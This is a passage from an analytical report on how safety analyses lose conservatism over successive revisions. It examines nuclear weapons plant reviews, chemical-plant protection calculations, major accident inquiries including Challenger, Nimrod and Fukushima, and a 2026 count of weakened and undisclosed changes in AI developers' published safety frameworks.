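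The Board did not say how many analyses were affected, but the timing suggests that much of the optimism predated any revision of the new documents. *Best Practices in Performing DSA Legacy Reviews*, a guide by EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, supports this explanation by attributing some inherited problems to the "initial rush" to comply with the rule and the learning that followed.

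The guide also gives a reason why such problems persist. A normal annual review concentrates on changes, so it can miss an assumption that has been wrong for fifteen years. A full search for old assumptions is similar but also covers what has not changed, and it may take six specialists three months. They have to find every calculation the analysis cites, which EFCOG warns may not be easy, and check whether each is still correct and relevant.

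### Nine years of plans at Pantex

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2019-01* (2019) describes a staff review of the hazard analyses for five types of weapon at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. It reports that the analyses identified adequate controls for the "vast majority" of credible accidents, but no controls or insufficient ones for some, including technicians falling against a weapon. The possible results of these accidents included a violent reaction of the high explosive or a nuclear detonation.

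One cause was the way the contractor screened accidents. It multiplied the chance of the initial mishap by the chance that the weapon would react, and used the product to decide whether the accident was credible. If a technician falls against a weapon once in 100 years, and one such blow in a million sets off the explosive, the product is a seemingly negligible one in 100 million a year. But when the consequences are this severe, the department's standard for work on nuclear weapons does not let a contractor rule out controls because the mishap is rare. Only the weapon's response counts, and a chance of one in a million per blow is a thousand times too high to ignore.

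The Board had raised this in July 2010. The contractor's plans for correcting it changed several times:

- A plan from 2011 set out to correct the analyses by the end of fiscal year 2015.
- A replacement in 2013 promised "continuous improvement through incremental change", with proposals on this problem due in February 2014.
- The 2015 and 2016 versions listed the work as "Ongoing" and no longer explained how it would finish.
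- The 2017 version stopped reporting its status.

A reader who compared the 2017 plan with the 2016 one would have noticed only a missing status entry, but one who went back to the 2011 plan would have seen that the contractor had abandoned a dated commitment. The hazard analyses may not have become less cautious in those years, because the fault was already there in 2010. The contractor had also failed to make the annual updates that federal rules require. In September 2018 the government approved interim measures such as clearing tripping hazards at the start of each shift. The Department of Energy has since reported that the Board closed the recommendation after a December 2024 briefing on whether the corrective work had been effective.

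### Layers of protection

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires companies that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, and to have a team update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The team must make sure the analysis matches the current plant. It can start afresh or work from the previous document. If it works from the previous document, it inherits the earlier team's judgements unless somebody challenges them.

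Many companies supplement this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simple calculation of how often an accident will get past all the safeguards. The analyst starts with the frequency of the initial failure and multiplies it by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. A safeguard that fails one time in ten reduces the calculated risk tenfold. The analyst then multiplies by conditional modifiers, such as the probability that leaking vapour ignites, and compares the result with a target.

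In an invented example, a fuel depot's target is one death in a million years from overfilling a tank.

| Step | Factor | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| A tank begins to overfill | 0.1 per year | 1 in 10 years |
| A separate high-level alarm fails, or the operator misses it | 0.1 | 1 in 100 years |
| Staff outside do not notice the overflow in time | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 years |
| The vapour ignites | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 years |
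| Someone is close enough to be killed | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 years |

The result misses the target by a factor of ten, so the company needs another safeguard, such as an automatic shutoff valve. At the next revalidation, an analyst points out that the ordinary level gauge also sounds an alarm in the control room. The analyst credits it with another tenfold reduction, so the depot now meets its target without a valve.

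That credit is valid only if the gauge's alarm is independent of everything else in the table. Suppose three overfills in ten begin because the gauge has stuck, so its alarm never sounds. In the other seven the alarm fails one time in ten, so its overall probability of failure is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.1), or 0.37. The alarm therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 2.7, and the expected frequency is one death in about 270,000 years. This estimate is still too optimistic if the same busy operator has to answer both alarms.

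### Fifteen fuel depot analyses after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in southern England and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar depots then sent layer of protection analyses of their tanks to the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined fifteen of these studies for the regulator, seven of them in detail. They worked from the companies' documents alone.

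The mistake in the invented example also occurred in real studies. One company counted a failure of its tank gauge as a cause of overfilling and then took credit for the same gauge's alarm. It also claimed a fivefold risk reduction for staff training and a twofold reduction for fire alarms and emergency procedures. The reviewers considered neither reduction valid, and together they amount to a factor of ten. Other studies double-counted low staffing at the depot, using it to reduce both the chance that somebody would be in the danger area and the chance of a death.

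Analysts often assigned a failure probability of 0.1 to an alarm and the operator's response to it. They took the figure from a table in the industry standard, without evidence that it suited their site. Their probabilities for ignition, for people being present and for death tended to be lower than the reviewers expected. Only one of the fifteen studies tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied only one of them.

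The total reductions varied widely. The estimated chance of the safeguards failing together ranged from one in five to one in 1,000. The product of the conditional modifiers ranged from 0.0004 to 0.07, excluding one study for which the published table gives an impossible probability of 10. Some of this spread comes from real differences between depots and from different ways of dividing up the calculation, but the reviewers also attributed much of the inconsistency to how rigorously the analysts worked and where they got their data.

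Not every error favoured the company. The reviewers thought the analysis with the training credit had exaggerated how often the gauge would fail. Despite the weak analysis, eleven of the fifteen studies recommended a new or better overfill protection system, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the problems they had found.

Three studies concluded that the existing equipment was enough, but in two of them a single different choice could have changed the result. One estimated 5.7 deaths per million years and passed because its target was ten. It would have failed the target of one that most of the other companies used, and the reviewers thought the looser target inappropriate. The second study estimated 0.8 against a target of one, so it would have failed if any one factor had been 25 per cent worse.

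The review covered only one version of each analysis, so it could not show whether companies had added credits at successive revalidations. The regulator and the industry have since published common guidance on such calculations, so current practice may be better than the 2009 findings suggest.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The fuel depot review compared different analysts at different sites. The ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001, had seven teams analyse the same plant, an ammonia store with one refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site together once and shared the answers to their questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) reported the results in *Assessment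 of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

Each team first used its own methods and assumptions. Six of the seven estimated how often accidents would happen, and the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail. The organisers then chose a common set of accidents and, in a second round, told the teams to use the same pipe lengths, hours of operation and numbers of deliveries.

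| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe, own assumptions | 1 in 50 million years | 1 in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
| The same pipe, common assumptions | 1 in 1.25 million years | 1 in 220,000 years | 6 |
| Rupture of a road tanker, own assumptions | 1 in 670 million years | 1 in 4.3 million years | 150 |
| The same tanker, common assumptions | 1 in 670 million years | 1 in 210,000 years | 3,100 |
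| Distance at which ammonia from a burst pressurised tank could kill | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe arose because the teams had interpreted the question differently. One team had analysed 10 metres of pipe and others as much as 900, and some had allowed for the pipe being empty most of the time. Once the teams settled these points, their estimates nearly matched. Disagreement about the tanker grew, because one team's revised estimate was more than 600 times its original one. Overall, the second round reduced the typical spread in frequencies to a factor of between ten and a hundred, with a few exceptions.

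For another accident, in which a hose or loading arm breaks away from a tanker, the estimates still differed by a factor of 14,000 after the second round. One team had included the chance that the driver moves off too early or somebody connects the arm badly, and had guessed how often these errors happen because there were no data. The other teams' estimates were much lower, but leaving out a cause of accidents for lack of data is hardly more rigorous than guessing its frequency.

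The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escapes at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold most of it. For a leak from a ship, the teams' assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. Lauridsen and colleagues listed the analyst's general level of conservatism among the sources of the spread in results. A planner deciding how close people may live to the ammonia store would get a very different answer depending on which team the operator had hired.

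The teams agreed much more closely on the order of importance of the hazards. All of them identified the main hazards, and those that calculated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. An analysis may therefore be reliable for deciding which safeguard to improve first but unreliable for judging whether the plant is just above or below a limit.

Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise on equipment reliability, in which each team's stated error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' results. If that is typical, the uncertainty range in an operator's own safety case does not show how much the result depends on the choice of analyst.

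This discretion makes it easy to erode conservatism without justification, and it also makes the erosion hard to prove. An operator could replace a cautious analyst with a more optimistic one, and the hazard distance could fall by a factor of several without anyone making an obvious mistake. But when a new analyst reports half the previous dose, the difference may be the kind of variation found among the ASSURANCE teams, and another new analyst might have reported double the previous dose.

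### Following plants through their revisions

These reviews show that weak assumptions are widespread and that analysts have wide discretion. None of them follows a sample of plants through successive revisions, so they don't show how often plants lose conservatism they once had. To measure that, researchers would have to choose plants without regard to known trouble, compare the same accident across every version of each plant's safety analysis, and record each changed input and the reason for it.

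Researchers would first look at the direction of the changes. If changing analysts only added random variation, the calculated dose would rise about as often as it fell. In a sample of 60 plants, it would fall at 40 or more by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If doses fell more often than they rose, the researchers would have to set aside the falls due to plant improvements or better data, and then recalculate each version with common inputs, as the ASSURANCE teams did in their second round.

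Much of the material already exists. Department of Energy contractors have to update their analyses every year, and the department gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in fiscal year 2025. Secrecy would limit what researchers could publish about weapons plants, and missing updates would leave gaps in the record at some of them, including Pantex.

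## What accident inquiries found about earlier safety analyses

After a fatal accident, investigators can demand the memos, drafts and minutes that outsiders seldom see. Accident inquiries can therefore trace successive judgements about a single hazard, which the surveys of plants could not do. Four such inquiries concern a space shuttle, a military aircraft, a nuclear power plant and an oil refinery. The shuttle is the clearest case of people relaxing a standard they had once held. At the nuclear plant, the standard became stricter with each revision but was still far too low.

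### Challenger: damage that became acceptable

The shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings a little over a quarter of an inch thick. The second ring backed up the first, and a layer of putty was meant to keep the gas away from both. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

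There were warnings before the first flight. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in January 1979 that Thiokol's defence of the joint was "completely unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered much. NASA kept the same basic joint but used larger rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the fit).

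| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded 0.053 inch of a primary ring | Did not raise it at the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | Recorded "Remedial action-none required" and accepted that erosion might recur |
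| January 1985 | Gas had passed four primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inch | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision was based on a margin of about 5 per cent. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held the pressure. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing a later test, in which a ring survived the loss of 0.125 inch, with the worst erosion seen so far in a joint between segments, 0.053 inch. His figure was much larger partly because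 he used the worst observed erosion instead of the worst predicted.

The nozzle ring inspected in June 1985 had eroded by nearly twice the earlier predicted maximum, which Thiokol had since lowered to 0.070 inch. Nobody mentioned the discrepancy at the top-level review before the next flight. Mulloy said the prediction applied only to a ring that had sealed. He and his colleagues concluded that this ring had been faulty from the start, and that putty had hidden the fault during a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch. They raised the check pressure to 200.

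Raising the leak-check pressure was a reasonable way to find faulty rings, but it also blew more holes in the putty, which directed jets of gas at the rings. When the nozzle joints were checked at 50 pounds per square inch, 12 per cent of flights had damage or leakage there. The figure rose to 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Both organisations knew that the check could cause the holes.

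The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized the officials' reasoning about margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had noted that the erosion on one flight reached a third of the ring's radius, and that a ring in an experiment failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. Engineers design a beam to carry three times its expected load to allow for surprises, such as a flaw in the steel. If the expected load cracks the beam, there is no safety factor, even if the bridge is still standing. The rings were not designed to erode, so erosion showed that the designers had misunderstood the joint, and nobody could predict how deep it would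 be next time.

The prediction of maximum erosion could not make up for this. It came from a curve fitted to measurements that ranged from half to twice the curve's values, so a ring could easily lose double the calculated amount.

Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, made by a different company. At first, NASA seems to have certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. It later applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Finally, officials argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman conceded that this might be true, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew it.

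### Nimrod: thirty years of flying as evidence

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, lists the design flaws he held responsible, which engineers had introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989.

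The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. The aircraft's original manufacturer had prepared it between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In his executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people preparing the safety case looked for documents to confirm this. He concluded that with proper care they would have found the fire risk and the crew would have lived.

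A long record of safe flying is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an aircraft type makes 10,000 flights without a fire, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000 per flight, and even that assumes that the aircraft and its use stay the same. The Nimrod had acquired air-to-air refuelling equipment, its parts were ageing, and the air force was flying it harder in Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Much of its thirty-year record therefore came from what was in effect a different aircraft. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists among the steps that led to the loss.

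According to the same speech, the manufacturer had not properly closed or reduced 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, when officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation. No engineer or airman at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. It also did not address the lack of fire suppression where the fuel and the hot pipe were close together.

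This was the aircraft's first safety case, so it could not have been less conservative than an earlier version. The successive judgements were made over three decades, while engineers modified the aircraft, leaks recurred and the Ministry of Defence put off its retirement. The safety case could have reopened all of these judgements if it had started from the hazards, but it assumed the aircraft was safe and so made them look better founded.

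### Fukushima: a design height that rose too slowly

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast. The main buildings of its four oldest reactors were on ground 10 metres above sea level, and its seawater pumps were at 4 metres. The report of the National Diet of Japan's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) together cover the history of the plant's tsunami estimates.

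| Year | Basis | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest water recorded at a nearby port, after the Chilean earthquake of 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008, not adopted | Large earthquake placed in the sea trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on the sea floor | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 14 to 15 m |

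The official design heights roughly doubled over the plant's life, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), modified the seawater pumps to match. Anyone comparing each height with the previous one would conclude that TEPCO was becoming more cautious.

In July 2002 a government body for earthquake research concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including stretches with no record of one. TEPCO's engineers worked out what this would mean for the Fukushima Daiichi plant only in 2008. They estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, with water more than 5 metres deep around the reactor buildings. Managers did not adopt the estimate and asked the civil engineers' society to study the matter further. TEPCO gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

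Selective re-analysis, such as asking for another study after an unwelcome result, makes calculated doses too low on average. TEPCO's request for another study wasn't plainly unreasonable, because experts disagreed about the government body's conclusion. But TEPCO took no precautions while it waited, and the regulator didn't demand any. The IAEA criticised both omissions.

### Tesoro Anacortes: safeguards that nobody checked

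On 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the fire killed seven workers. Over many years, hot hydrogen had seeped into the steel and reacted with its carbon, leaving the metal full of tiny cracks. *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, 2014) covers the refinery's hazard reviews back to one from 1996, when Shell owned the refinery.

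That review recognised hydrogen damage as a hazard and listed safeguards against it. The Board found that these entries were general statements that relied on judgement, and that the reviewers had not tested whether the safeguards worked. Later reviews did not correct this, which is a risk when a team works from the previous document.

Tesoro also relied on a more specific safeguard, an industry chart called the Nelson curve, which shows the temperatures and hydrogen pressures below which a given steel should be safe from hydrogen damage. Tesoro's specialists compared the exchanger's design conditions with the curve, without measurements of the actual conditions at the point that later failed. They concluded that the steel was not susceptible, so nobody inspected it for this kind of damage. The Board reconstructed the actual conditions and found that the steel had probably failed while operating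 below the curve. The curve was based on failures that companies had chosen to report, and it was wrong for this steel. The American Petroleum Institute added a lower curve for some welded carbon steel in 2016.

The exchangers had also often leaked during start-up, sometimes causing fires. Operators had come to treat the leaks as normal, and supervisors brought in extra people to deal with them, which is why so many workers were beside the exchanger when it burst.

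### Why the judgements went wrong

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design does not allow for, analyse it, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The flight succeeds, and the decision becomes a precedent for the next, slightly worse case. In her account, people follow the rules and believe their own conclusions. If she is right, revisions to safety analyses are likely to be recorded openly, to cite earlier acceptances as evidence, and to raise the tolerated level soon after operating experience has exceeded it.

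The shuttle's records match this process closely up to early 1985, as reviewers accepted erosion because it was within the range seen on earlier flights. The leaks at Anacortes and on the Nimrod also fit, though they are less well documented. Fukushima does not, because there had been no series of minor floods for people to get used to. Even at Thiokol, some people did not come to accept the erosion as normal. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing of a catastrophe that would cost lives. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!". That December Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although the problem was still unsolved. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had prepared the request, why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He evidently did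 not believe that the problem had become normal.

Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from understanding a risk, even if nobody intends to hide it. Specialists know the details, and each level of management gets a shorter version. If this is right, warnings and qualifications should disappear as an analysis moves upward. In February 1985 Thiokol's 18-page analysis of O-ring damage, which named cold as a factor, became a single chart with no mention of temperature by the time it reached NASA's top-level review. The Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch Challenger did not know the joint's recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. But structural secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commission also found that a briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 had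 been detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a broader mechanism in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation, which nobody can see until somebody crosses it. Because a well-protected system has several defences, weakening one usually has no visible effect. His account predicts that revisions will tend to save money or work, especially when budgets or schedules are tight, and that each will make sense to the person who makes it.

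Several of the cases show evidence of pressure to save time or money. NASA approved the waiver for the missing backup less than a week before a flight in April 1983. Two of its managers said this was done to let the flight go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied any connection. In *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the Nimrod inquiry on defence cuts, Haddon-Cave described how savings targets and reorganisation made airworthiness a lower priority just as an ageing fleet needed more care. A sea wall at Fukushima would have cost a great deal. But almost every organisation is short of money and time, so finding such pressure before an accident proves little. A better test would compare the revisions an organisation made when money and time were short with those it made when they were plentiful, but none of these inquiries did so.

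Decoupling comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 paper by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to satisfy outsiders, but do the real work by other rules. A safety document can then become stricter without any change in practice, which normalisation would not predict. This happened with the O-rings in December 1982, when NASA stated in its official list that the joint had no dependable backup and that a leak could destroy the shuttle. Managers still treated the second ring as a backup and flew the same joint. The 1985 launch constraint was also strict on paper, but Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights.

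The Presidential Commission noticed another sign of decoupling when no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. The Nimrod safety case is the best example, since most of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had never heard of it. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases in general had fallen into this pattern, with auditors checking the process and not the substance. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves and call them "risk cases". All four explanations can be true of the same organisation. Structural secrecy and decoupling might also explain what AI developers leave out of their changelogs.

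### What an inquiry cannot know

All this evidence comes from failures. Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the warnings from hundreds of other worries that came to nothing. They also cannot say how often similar revisions did no harm.

The Challenger records contain two such cases. NASA had relaxed its rules on cracked turbine blades much as it had relaxed those on O-rings, and all three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Thiokol had borrowed the joint design from the Titan rocket, in which gas regularly broke through the putty to a single O-ring, yet more than a thousand joints had flown without a failure. We know about these cases only because the investigators looked beyond the part that failed.

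NASA and Thiokol made a related mistake on the night before the launch, when they discussed whether cold weather damaged the rings. They looked only at flights with damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75 °F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the flights without damage. Seals between the booster segments were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 °F or warmer, and on all four flights with joints at 63 °F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Challenger's joints were at 31 °F. Anyone who estimates the danger of relaxing a standard from accident reports alone makes the same mistake, because those reports leave out the cases without accidents.

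Hindsight is a particular problem in judging the Fukushima case. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because it doubted that the evidence behind the 2008 tsunami estimate was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. Higher courts upheld the acquittals. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that the government was not liable. The earthquake was much larger than the one assumed in the estimate, and the court thought a sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept the water out.

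The best reply to the objection is that much of the evidence dates from before the accidents, so a reader can ask the same four questions about a decision without using its outcome. After the June 1985 inspection, Mulloy and his colleagues had a reason to keep flying, but the damage had exceeded the maximum in Thiokol's model, and Mulloy himself said it was something they "certainly did not understand". The evidence did not support the decision, and a safe landing by Challenger would not have changed that. Even if the steel at Anacortes had held, the reviewers would have had no evidence that the listed safeguards worked.

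TEPCO's decision is harder to judge by this test, because its managers gave a reason for waiting and competent people disagreed about the evidence. Its clearest failure was not telling the regulator, for nearly three years, about a tsunami estimate two and a half times the plant's design height.

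## Counts of what changed between versions of AI safety frameworks

None of the surveys of nuclear and chemical plants followed a sample of plants through successive safety analyses. This kind of study is much easier for AI safety frameworks because the documents are public, the oldest dates from September 2023, and no developer had issued more than nine numbered versions by July 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions commitment by commitment and checked each material change against the developer's account of the revision.

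By Zhu's count, when developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75 per cent of the time. Developers failed to identify 64 per cent of all material changes in their accounts on a strict reading, and 30 per cent on a lenient one.

### How Zhu coded a change

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from twelve developers. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had issued only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions between them, and Zhu traced twelve. Anthropic had published most of the others with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, and Zhu treated those as fully disclosed.

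Zhu counted commitments, meaning any statement that the developer does, will or may do something. Across the twelve revisions, Zhu found 710 commitments, about three quarters of them from the earlier versions and the rest new in the later ones. For each, Zhu assessed whether it had changed materially, in which direction, and whether someone who read only the developer's account would know.

In 2025, for example, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. The change is material because it alters when Microsoft must act, and it is a weakening because Microsoft now has to act less often. Microsoft's changelog describes it as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". From this, a reader can learn that the interval changed, but not that it doubled. Zhu calls this partially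 announced. Such a change counts as silent under the strict reading but not under the lenient one, which includes only changes that the developer did not mention at all.

Zhu also treats "will" and "must" as stronger than "intend" and "aim", and those as stronger than "may" and "consider", so changing "will" to "may" weakens a commitment. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example". If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened. If a commitment remains only in another company document, or only as a recommendation, Zhu codes it as relocated.

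| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
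| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

### Do developers mostly weaken their commitments?

The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, of which 306 changed materially. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these, which is 75 per cent of the changed commitments and about 43 per cent of the total. They strengthened 14 per cent of the total and left the other 43 per cent materially unchanged. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions. No single developer accounts for the result, since the share of changed commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever developer Zhu leaves out.

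But the 306 changes do not include the 173 commitments that developers added. With these included, weakenings are 48 per cent of all material changes. Zhu's 75 per cent counts removals but not additions, which raises the share of weakenings. A fairer comparison counts both or neither. For the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu reports the outcomes separately. In these revisions, developers weakened 148 commitments that stayed in the framework and strengthened 54, so weakenings are 73 per cent of the changes when removals, relocations and additions are left out.

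A third of the new commitments come from Meta's version 2. Without Meta, weakenings make up 55 per cent of all material changes. The count of Naver's additions is probably too high, because the company's 2024 framework was available in English only as a summary page, and a commitment missing from the summary looks new in the full text.

Zhu's count gives every commitment the same weight, so Microsoft doubling its discussion interval counts as much as Anthropic removing its commitment to pause. The figures of 75 and 48 per cent therefore do not measure how much protection the frameworks gained or lost. New commitments do not necessarily make up for weakened ones. A developer that drops a promise to pause training and adds a promise to publish an annual report has made one change in each direction, but the first could matter far more in an emergency.

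The rule on mixed changes also raises the share of weakenings, but not by enough to reverse the result. Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed. Weakenings make up 70 per cent of the changes if these are excluded, and about 58 per cent if they are all counted as strengthenings.

Fifty per cent is also the wrong baseline for the 75 per cent, because careless redrafting would not necessarily strengthen as many commitments as it weakened. A commitment that already says "will" can be strengthened only by widening its scope or making its trigger earlier. A developer whose first framework was full of firm commitments would therefore tend to weaken more of them than it strengthened, even if it redrafted at random. Zhu acknowledges that no theory predicts equal numbers.

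Most importantly, Zhu's codes do not record whether a change was justified. A developer may weaken a commitment because it learned that the promised test does not work. Of the four questions that help to identify unjustified erosion, the codes provide an answer only to the one about disclosure. The 75 per cent is the share of changes that loosened a commitment, with or without good reason.

### How much the developers disclosed

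Eight of the traced revisions came with a changelog, an announcement or both. They contain 392 material changes, of which the developers fully announced 36 per cent, partially announced 34 per cent and did not mention 30 per cent. The partially announced changes account for the gap between the strict and lenient figures. In these cases, as with Microsoft's, the developer's account names the subject of the change but doesn't say what changed.

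xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so its 88 material changes are not in these percentages. If they counted as undisclosed, the strict figure would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient one to 43. On the other hand, the figures also leave out Anthropic's redlined revisions, which hid nothing. Zhu traced one of them as a check and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, though it could not tell a reader which of its edits were important.

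The results also depend on the unit counted. A changelog may use one line to describe a change that affects three commitments, so a count of commitments would record several omissions where a reader of the whole document might see one. When Zhu instead counted sections of a framework, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict figure fell to 49 per cent and the lenient figure to 20 per cent.

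Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, but the pattern is weak because there were only eight revisions. Microsoft published six items for 21 material changes and, on the strict reading, failed to identify 86 per cent of them. Accounts in continuous prose left out 70 per cent of changes and itemised ones 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The share left out did not fall after a California law on frameworks took effect in January 2026. On the strict reading, it was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show an effect either way.

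Zhu found that developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if developers did not mention it, 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings were silent. The strict reading also counts changes they mentioned without making the direction clear, which raises the figures to 70 and 52 per cent. By Zhu's counts, developers made the direction clear for 45 per cent of the weakenings they mentioned and 68 per cent of the strengthenings.

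The statistical support for this is moderate. Zhu's test gives a 2 per cent probability of a difference this large by chance, but it treats every change as independent. All the changes in one revision share a single changelog, so a few poor changelogs can produce much of the result. Zhu raises this objection to the same kind of test when comparing prose accounts with itemised ones. The pattern also holds within seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would show the pattern about 4 per cent of the time. But four of those seven revisions contain four strengthenings or fewer, so coding one or two changes differently could change the result for some of them.

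Zhu attributes the many partial announcements to structural secrecy, and the difference between weakenings and strengthenings to decoupling. The evidence for the second explanation is weak, because the difference disappears on the lenient reading. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to conceal anything, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be most enthusiastic about the new measures.

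### Who did the coding

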